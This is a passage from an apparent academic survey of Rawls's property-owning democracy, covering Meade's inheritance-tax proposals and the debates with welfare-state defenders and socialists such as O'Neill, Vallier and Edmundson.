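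Earnings help small owners to catch up, because the same saving from wages adds proportionally more to a small property than to a fortune. Returns on property widen the gap, since large owners get better advice and can spread their risks. Saving could narrow or widen it, because people with higher incomes can save a larger fraction, but those who already have property have less need to (pp. 43–45).

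An invented example shows how strongly saving affects the relative gap between small and large owners. Two people each earn 20 a year from work. The first owns 10, which yields 3 per cent, and saves 5 per cent of his total income, so his property grows by about 10 per cent a year. The second owns 1,000, which yields 6 per cent, and saves 30 per cent of her total income, so her property grows by 2.4 per cent a year. He is catching up in relative terms, although she adds 24 a year and he adds only about 1. If he could save only 1 per cent of his income, his property would grow by about 2 per cent a year, and he would fall further behind.

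Families then combine and divide what people have accumulated (pp. 46–47). If people married at random, rich heirs would usually marry someone poorer and inherited fortunes would gradually even out, but the rich tend to marry the rich. Small families also concentrate wealth, because fewer children share the inheritance. Meade also gives luck a large role, and he admits to "almost complete ignorance" about how closely children's earning power follows their parents' wealth (p. 49).

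Meade's analysis only partly supports Rawls's expectation that fair bargains will still concentrate wealth, because some of the forces Meade describes reduce inequality. He expected wealth to settle into a distribution that was "unequal, but not indefinitely unequal" (p. 43). The degree of inequality depends on the size of each effect, which he had too little evidence to estimate.

### Taxing gifts and bequests

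Meade wanted a tax that would do little to discourage people from building a fortune but would encourage them to disperse it. The tax would have to cover gifts made during life as well as bequests, since otherwise owners could avoid it by giving their wealth away before they died. He compares four versions (pp. 52–54).

| What sets the tax rate | Encourages owners to divide a fortune? | Encourages them to choose people with little? | Main weakness |
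|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the whole estate | No | No | The tax is the same however the owner divides the estate |
| The size of each gift or bequest | Yes | No | Owners can pay less by giving in instalments |
| The gift plus the recipient's existing wealth | Yes | Yes | It discourages future heirs from saving |
| Everything the recipient has received in gifts and inheritances over a lifetime | Yes | Partly: it favours people who have inherited little | It does not discourage gifts to people who made their own fortunes |

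Britain's estate duty at the time was of the first kind, with rates that rose from 1 per cent to 80 per cent. Under the second, an estate of £1 million might be taxed at 80 per cent if it went to one heir, but at only 6 per cent if the owner left £10,000 to each of a hundred people. If all hundred were already rich, however, the distribution of wealth would change little.

A tax that also counts the recipient's existing wealth deals with this. Meade worked out a scale for it in an appendix (pp. 77–78). Someone who inherited £100,000 would pay £49,000 if they had owned nothing before, but £89,000 if they already had £100,000. This tax would equalise wealth more than a tax on lifetime receipts, but heirs who had saved would pay more than heirs who had spent everything. The tax on lifetime receipts avoids penalising thrift, and it is easier to administer because officials need only a record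 of each gift, not a valuation of everything a person owns. Meade recommends it in his conclusion (p. 67).

Rawls cites Meade when he suggests in *Theory* that the tax be progressive "at the beneficiary's end" (p. 245). That phrase fits any version but the first. The *Restatement* bases the tax on what each person receives, which also leaves open which of the others Rawls meant. If the rate depended only on the size of each bequest, a rich parent could pass a fortune to one child in a series of smaller gifts. A tax on lifetime receipts would prevent that.

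Meade supported taxes, but he thought it just as important to help people with little property acquire more, through investment trusts for small savers, employee share schemes, and arrangements for tenants of public housing to buy their homes in instalments (p. 55). He also worried that able and enterprising people might leave a country that adopted his programme on its own, and he urged the liberal countries to keep their policies broadly similar (pp. 67–68).

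### Where Rawls parts from Meade

Meade says his measures are needed mostly "to supplement rather than to replace" the policies of the welfare state (p. 67), whereas Rawls treats property-owning democracy and welfare-state capitalism as rival regimes. Tomé concludes that Meade wanted to correct capitalism and Rawls wanted to replace it. This matches how they described their aims but overstates the practical difference. By "welfare state" Meade means a policy of taxing the rich to help the poor, while Rawls means a whole social system in which such a policy exists alongside highly concentrated ownership. Meade also objects to concentrated ownership, and Rawls keeps transfers for people who fall ill or lose their jobs.

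Meade and Rawls also differ on public ownership. Meade treats it as a matter of degree, so a country can have more of it while also spreading private property more widely. Rawls describes property-owning democracy and liberal socialism as separate regimes and leaves each country to choose between them. His two principles do not rule out Meade's mixture of public ownership and widespread private property, but he does not discuss it when he compares the five regimes.

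Meade warns that if universities select purely on ability, the most able students will go on to earn the most and accumulate the most property, and wealth could end up more unequal than before (pp. 56–57). Rawls's difference principle would limit those inequalities even if they arose under fair opportunity.

Meade openly endorsed eugenics as part of his own response (pp. 58–60). He expected that as opportunities became more equal, earnings would increasingly reflect inborn ability, and he wanted people with low earning capacity to have fewer children relative to those with high earning capacity. He proposed making contraception easily available to everyone, with particular attention to what he called "problem families", and raising taxes on childless high earners relative to those with children. He insisted that nobody would be compelled. He thought the policy would also help disperse property,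 because large fortunes would be divided among more children.

Rawls's account of property-owning democracy contains no eugenic proposals. Tomé argues that Rawls would have rejected them because equal liberty forbids the state to favour or penalise women according to how many children they have. Tomé infers this indirectly from a footnote about abortion in another of Rawls's books, and the argument applies much better to Meade's eugenic tax proposal than to free access to contraception. In any case, Meade's taxes on wealth and inheritance do not depend on his eugenics, so Rawls could adopt those taxes without it.

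The influence later ran the other way as well: Kamaga, in *Meade and Rawls*, discusses how *Theory* affected Meade's later book *The Just Economy*.

Rawls's account also makes no use of automation. Meade forecast that automation would reduce the share of income that comes from work, which would make his case more urgent. He did not rest his case entirely on this forecast, since property was already very unequal in 1964 and property income already substantial (pp. 66–67). Rawls's political objection does not depend on the forecast, because a small class of owners could dominate politics even if most income came from wages.

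## Where defenders of the welfare state and socialists disagree with Rawls

Meade wanted wide ownership to supplement the welfare state. Several of Rawls's critics take a similar view, and some argue that a welfare state could satisfy his principles without dispersing capital. Socialists object because they doubt that private capital can stay dispersed.

### Is the comparison fair?

Rawls describes welfare-state capitalism as a regime that does not aim at the fair value of the political liberties, and he assumes that a regime will not achieve what it does not aim at. Its failure follows almost immediately from these two premises. O'Neill suspects that this is a straw man, because real welfare states have often aimed higher, such as those built by the post-war governments of the Swedish Social Democrats and the British Labour Party. Some European governments also used their schools to spread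 human capital before people entered the market, which is part of what Rawls wants from a property-owning democracy. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, also cites Schemmel's argument that a universal, Nordic-style welfare state could overcome Rawls's criticisms.

O'Neill thinks Rawls treats property-owning democracy as a single package when it really combines three kinds of policy: spreading the ownership of capital, taxing inheritances and gifts, and keeping money out of politics. A government could adopt some of these without the others. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, for example, have proposed giving every young adult $80,000, paid for by heavy inheritance taxes. Their scheme would weaken the link between family wealth and a child's prospects, but people could still build up very unequal fortunes during their lives.

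For that reason O'Neill thinks a welfare state could achieve fair equality of opportunity through inheritance taxes and excellent public schools, even if a few people controlled most of the capital. Samuel Freeman, another interpreter of Rawls, disagrees because he reads the principle as requiring that people in every income class have a real and continuing opportunity to control capital. O'Neill's reading is closer to the text, which concerns people's prospects "regardless of their social class of origin" (*Restatement*, §13.2, p. 44). The principle requires that a cleaner's daughter be able to become an owner, but it doesn't require that cleaners own capital.

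Suppose a welfare state publicly adopted fair value and fair opportunity as aims but left ownership concentrated. It would still be welfare-state capitalism if the pattern of ownership defines the regime. If the regime's aims define it, as they do in an ideal institutional description, it would not be any of the five regimes Rawls lists. Rawls can protect his verdict by insisting on the second definition, but then the verdict doesn't apply to a reforming welfare state of this kind.

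Weithman defends Rawls by imagining a welfare state whose poorest citizens happen to be better off than they would be under any other system. This state would satisfy the difference principle without being designed to, so it would be only "fortuitously just". Weithman argues that institutions educate citizens, who learn to treat one another as free and equal partly because they know their institutions aim at reciprocity. Citizens cannot learn this from a regime without that aim. This is a good answer to a welfare state that succeeds by luck, but it doesn't apply to one that announces the aim and pursues it.

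His second step deals with mixed regimes. Krouse and McPherson had already argued that Rawls's principles require a mixed regime. Such a regime might pursue a single conception of justice while borrowing institutions from both the welfare state and property-owning democracy. Weithman is persuaded by O'Neill's case for this and thinks Rawls would have accepted the amendment, because Rawls discussed regimes mainly to show what his principles would look like in practice. Weithman thinks existing welfare states are mixed in a different way, since they pursue several aims and have no principle for weighing one against another. That may be true of most of them, and it is a reason to reform their aims, but it doesn't show that they must first disperse capital.

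Other defenders of the welfare state accept Rawls's principles but dispute his facts. Kevin Vallier argues that property-owning democracy would do worse by those principles than welfare-state capitalism. He says that even with well-meaning citizens, it would weaken incentives and require information that governments don't have. With ordinary citizens and officials, he adds, it would also create state powers that people would be tempted to abuse. *Rawls and the Market Economy*, in National Affairs, argues that Rawls misunderstood the effects of free markets, and that his framework supports a vigorous market with a welfare state far more generous than the American one. Practical objections like these matter to anyone deciding whether to build a property-owning democracy, but they don't refute Rawls's claim about which regime would be just if it worked, because he deliberately set aside questions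 of incentives and competence.

Narveson (2017), in *‘Property-Owning Democracy’? ‘Liberal Socialism’?*, rejects Rawls's principles themselves, or at least doubts that they have much content. He imagines an entrepreneur who will greatly improve production only in return for 90 per cent of the gain. Everyone else is better off or no worse off, and Narveson says Rawls has no principled reason to refuse. If so, the difference principle would permit ordinary laissez-faire capitalism.

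The difference principle requires the greatest benefit to the worst-off group, so it is not enough that nobody loses. Suppose an entrepreneur's improvement is worth 100 and the entrepreneur would go ahead for 40. By Rawls's standard, a tax that leaves the entrepreneur 40 and passes 60 to the poorest is better than an arrangement that leaves the entrepreneur 90. Narveson is right only about entrepreneurs who would not act for less. In those cases the difference principle allows the inequality, and any objection has to rest on fair equality of opportunity or the fair value of the political liberties.

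Jeppe von Platz takes a third approach. He keeps Rawls's general ideal of democratic equality but denies that reciprocity requires the difference principle. He would let citizens choose among four principles, each combined with a guaranteed minimum: equal shares, shares that match each person's contribution, the highest average utility, and the difference principle. He would also guarantee everyone a job and strengthen workers' bargaining power. *Can Democratic Equality Justify Capitalism?* (2024) sets out his view and rejects it.

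The 2024 paper uses the example of a lottery to argue against maximising average utility. Everyone works, a few winners drawn at random receive nearly all the income, and the rest get just enough for their basic needs. If the winners' pleasures were intense enough, this could maximise average utility. The losers had an equal chance at the start, but they could reasonably reject a scheme that sacrifices them for other people's enjoyment.

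The paper's argument about contribution is less decisive. In a competitive market, employers pay each worker what the last one hired adds to output. If three equally able workers add 10, 8 and 6 in turn, each earns 6, although together they add 24. The paper concludes that pay does not match contribution. It prefers a measure from game theory called the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every possible order of joining. But if the workers can produce nothing without machines supplied by a single owner, the owner's Shapley value is 13 and each worker's is less than 4. By this measure, the market wage of 6 fails to match each worker's contribution because it is higher.

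Von Platz falls back on the claim that any division of income is fair if capital and labour bargain as equals. A job guarantee would make bargaining more equal, because workers could refuse a bad offer and still have a job. But owners of large fortunes could still hold out much longer than workers and decide where to invest. His defence therefore requires that bargaining power can be equal even when ownership is very unequal, which is close to what Rawls denies.

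### Would election rules be enough?

Rawls answers the socialist charge that equal political rights are merely formal by listing reforms to protect the fair value of the political liberties, such as public election funding and donation limits (§45.3, pp. 149–150). None of these reforms changes who owns capital. O'Neill asks why, if they answer the socialists, a welfare state couldn't adopt them too. Rawls also holds that society makes the rules of property, so the law could forbid companies to spend their funds on politics, or cap what a rich person may give. O'Neill calls this approach "insulation" because it leaves wealth unequal but stops people from turning it into political influence.

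Rawls may have thought that election rules can insulate politics from wealth only when property is also dispersed. In *Theory* he asks for both. O'Neill replies that Rawls would then need to show why election rules must fail on their own, but concedes that dispersing property might protect political equality more securely.

Edmundson argues that rules limiting the political influence of wealthy people are likely to fail, because wealthy people can use the influence they already have to weaken the rules or keep legislators from passing them. Courts can also strike such rules down. Edmundson cites a line of United States Supreme Court decisions from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to *McCutcheon v. Federal Election Commission* (2014). These cases show that limits on political money are vulnerable where judges treat them as limits on speech, but not that inequality of wealth caused the decisions or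 that a country with a different constitution would have the same trouble.

Election rules also do nothing about owners' power to withhold investment. If owners dislike a policy, they can invest less or move their money abroad, which puts pressure on a government that needs jobs and tax revenue even if nobody has donated to a party. O'Neill thinks Rawls's answer to his socialist critics is likely to depend on this issue. Dispersing capital might not solve the problem either, because a million small savers could move their money in response to a new tax without coordinating. But they would also be workers and users of public services, so they might have more to gain from the tax than a few large owners would.

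Narveson doubts there is much of a problem. He says that economic power is only the ability to make people more valuable offers, and that companies lobby legislators just as trade unions and civil liberties groups do. He calls the record of wealthy people in influencing elections "pretty shaky". Mitt Romney was very rich and well funded but lost to Barack Obama in 2012, and in 2016 many Americans of modest means voted for the billionaire Donald Trump.

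Two presidential elections are weak evidence against Rawls. He worries in *Theory* partly that private money determines which proposals reach the voters, and it could do so whichever candidate won. The comparison with trade unions is also incomplete, since fair value requires roughly equal chances of influence, which the right to lobby does not give people. Narveson argues more convincingly that nobody can measure fair value without contested assumptions. Rawls gives no scale for it, but he asks only for rough equality, and people can recognise very large differences in influence without an exact measure.

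Researchers can study the question by comparing the policies a government adopts with those that people at different income levels say they want. If laws followed the wishes of high earners in a country with public election funding and strict donation limits, O'Neill's case would be weaker. But this finding would not isolate the effect of owning capital, because high earners include surgeons and managers with little property, and the largest owners are too few to appear in most surveys. It also would not show why policy followed high earners' wishes. They might vote more often, or share the education and outlook of the people in parliament, and spreading capital would not necessarily change either.

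O'Neill doesn't conclude that a welfare state with good election rules would be fully just. He thinks the best argument for dispersing capital comes from the difference principle, which applies to positions of authority and the social conditions that support self-respect as well as to income. If a small elite made every investment decision, a government could still use transfers to equalise incomes, but everyone else would have to work in jobs and workplaces that the elite had designed. O'Neill adds that some recipients might come to see the transfers as a mark of lower status.

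This argument does not depend on the disputed facts about money and elections, but it requires more than wide ownership. A household with a few shares in an investment trust gets some income and security from them but almost no say over any firm. To spread authority too, a society would have to change how firms make decisions.

### Can private capital stay dispersed?

Marx would say that even a well-designed property-owning democracy generates political and economic forces that make it very different from its ideal description. Rawls says that, on this view, no system with private ownership of productive assets can satisfy the two principles of justice (§52.2, p. 178). Meade's account of how property becomes concentrated only partly supports this view, since he also found forces that counteract concentration.

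Rawls calls the objection "a major difficulty" and doesn't claim to refute it. Even if it is largely true, he says, we must still ask whether liberal socialism would do significantly better. If it would, justice as fairness favours liberal socialism. But we must compare "actuality with actuality" in a particular country's circumstances, not one regime's ideal with the other's reality. By the same rule, we can't condemn Sweden by comparing its actual inequalities with an imaginary property-owning democracy. The rule is fair but hard to apply, because neither regime Rawls favours has ever existed.

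Rawls expects a further complaint from Marx, that his account neglects democracy in the workplace (§52.3, pp. 178–179). He answers that property-owning democracy leaves room for the worker-managed firms that John Stuart Mill hoped for. Mill thought people would prefer working in such firms so much that they would accept lower wages, allowing the firms to compete with capitalist ones and gradually replace them. This hasn't happened. Rawls wonders whether Mill was wrong about what people want or whether the firms never had a fair chance, in which case temporary subsidies might be justified, but he says he has "no idea of the answers".

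Edmundson thinks Rawls's own theory settles the choice in favour of socialism. His argument relies on the order in which Rawls imagines people making decisions about justice. They first choose principles without knowing anything about their own society. Delegates to a constitutional convention then learn general facts about that society, though still not their own place in it, and design a constitution. Legislators later pass laws under it. The fair value of the political liberties belongs to the first principle, so the delegates must secure it rather than leave it to the legislature.

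The delegates would know what Edmundson calls the "fact of domination". Unequal wealth tends to become unequal political influence, and people with more influence use it to increase both. They would also know that constitutional governments have historically failed to secure the fair value of the political liberties. As Edmundson understands property-owning democracy, its constitution permits private ownership of productive assets but does not guarantee it, so the legislature decides how far to allow it. But the legislature is where the wealthy exert their influence. Careful delegates would not risk a basic liberty by leaving the decision there, for the same reason that Rawls thinks people choosing principles would not gamble on utilitarianism. They would write public ownership of the means of production into the constitution.

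Edmundson calls for public ownership of only the "commanding heights" of the economy, so small businesses could remain private. Firms could compete in markets, and incomes could still differ within the limits of the difference principle. He adds that public ownership is relatively easy to verify, whereas nobody can say precisely how much private capital endangers political equality. In his view, Rawlsians who reject this conclusion must weaken the guarantee of fair value and then take welfare-state capitalism seriously again.

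Holt (2017), in *The Requirements of Justice and Liberal Socialism*, also concludes that liberal socialism realises the two principles significantly better. He puts more weight on fair equality of opportunity, which he thinks already requires most of the redistribution that people usually attribute to the difference principle. But Holt describes wealth as eroding the fair value of the basic liberties in general, whereas Rawls guarantees fair value only for the political liberties.

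The best reply to Edmundson is that public ownership also concentrates power. The officials who supervise the commanding heights and decide which enterprises get credit could favour their allies or punish critics. Rawls saw this danger. He says that legislators and parties need independence from concentrated private power in a regime with private property, and from "government control and bureaucratic power" under liberal socialism (§45.3, p. 150). O'Neill makes the related point that who owns capital and how widely power is spread are separate questions. Both social and private ownership may disperse power well or badly.

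This also weakens Edmundson's point about verification. Citizens can check whether the state owns the steel industry much more easily than whether the industry's managers have captured the ministry. His worry about fragile election rules also applies to his own solution, since judges who would strike down a limit on donations might also read a clause on public ownership narrowly. Because Edmundson allows unequal incomes, some people would still have more money to spend on politics, so a socialist regime would need Rawls's election rules as well.

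Edmundson has a stronger case against leaving ownership entirely to ordinary legislation, but delegates who feared domination could instead write a duty to disperse private capital into the constitution. Edmundson objects that keeping private holdings equal would require extensive restrictions on sales, loans and gifts. Citing Vallier, he adds that enforcing these restrictions might take a vast bureaucracy that would itself threaten political equality. But Rawls asks only for wide ownership, which would need much less policing than equal ownership. Rawls also asked for comparisons of actual regimes, and Edmundson, who argues from constitutional design, does not compare how much policing wide private ownership and a publicly owned economy would need.
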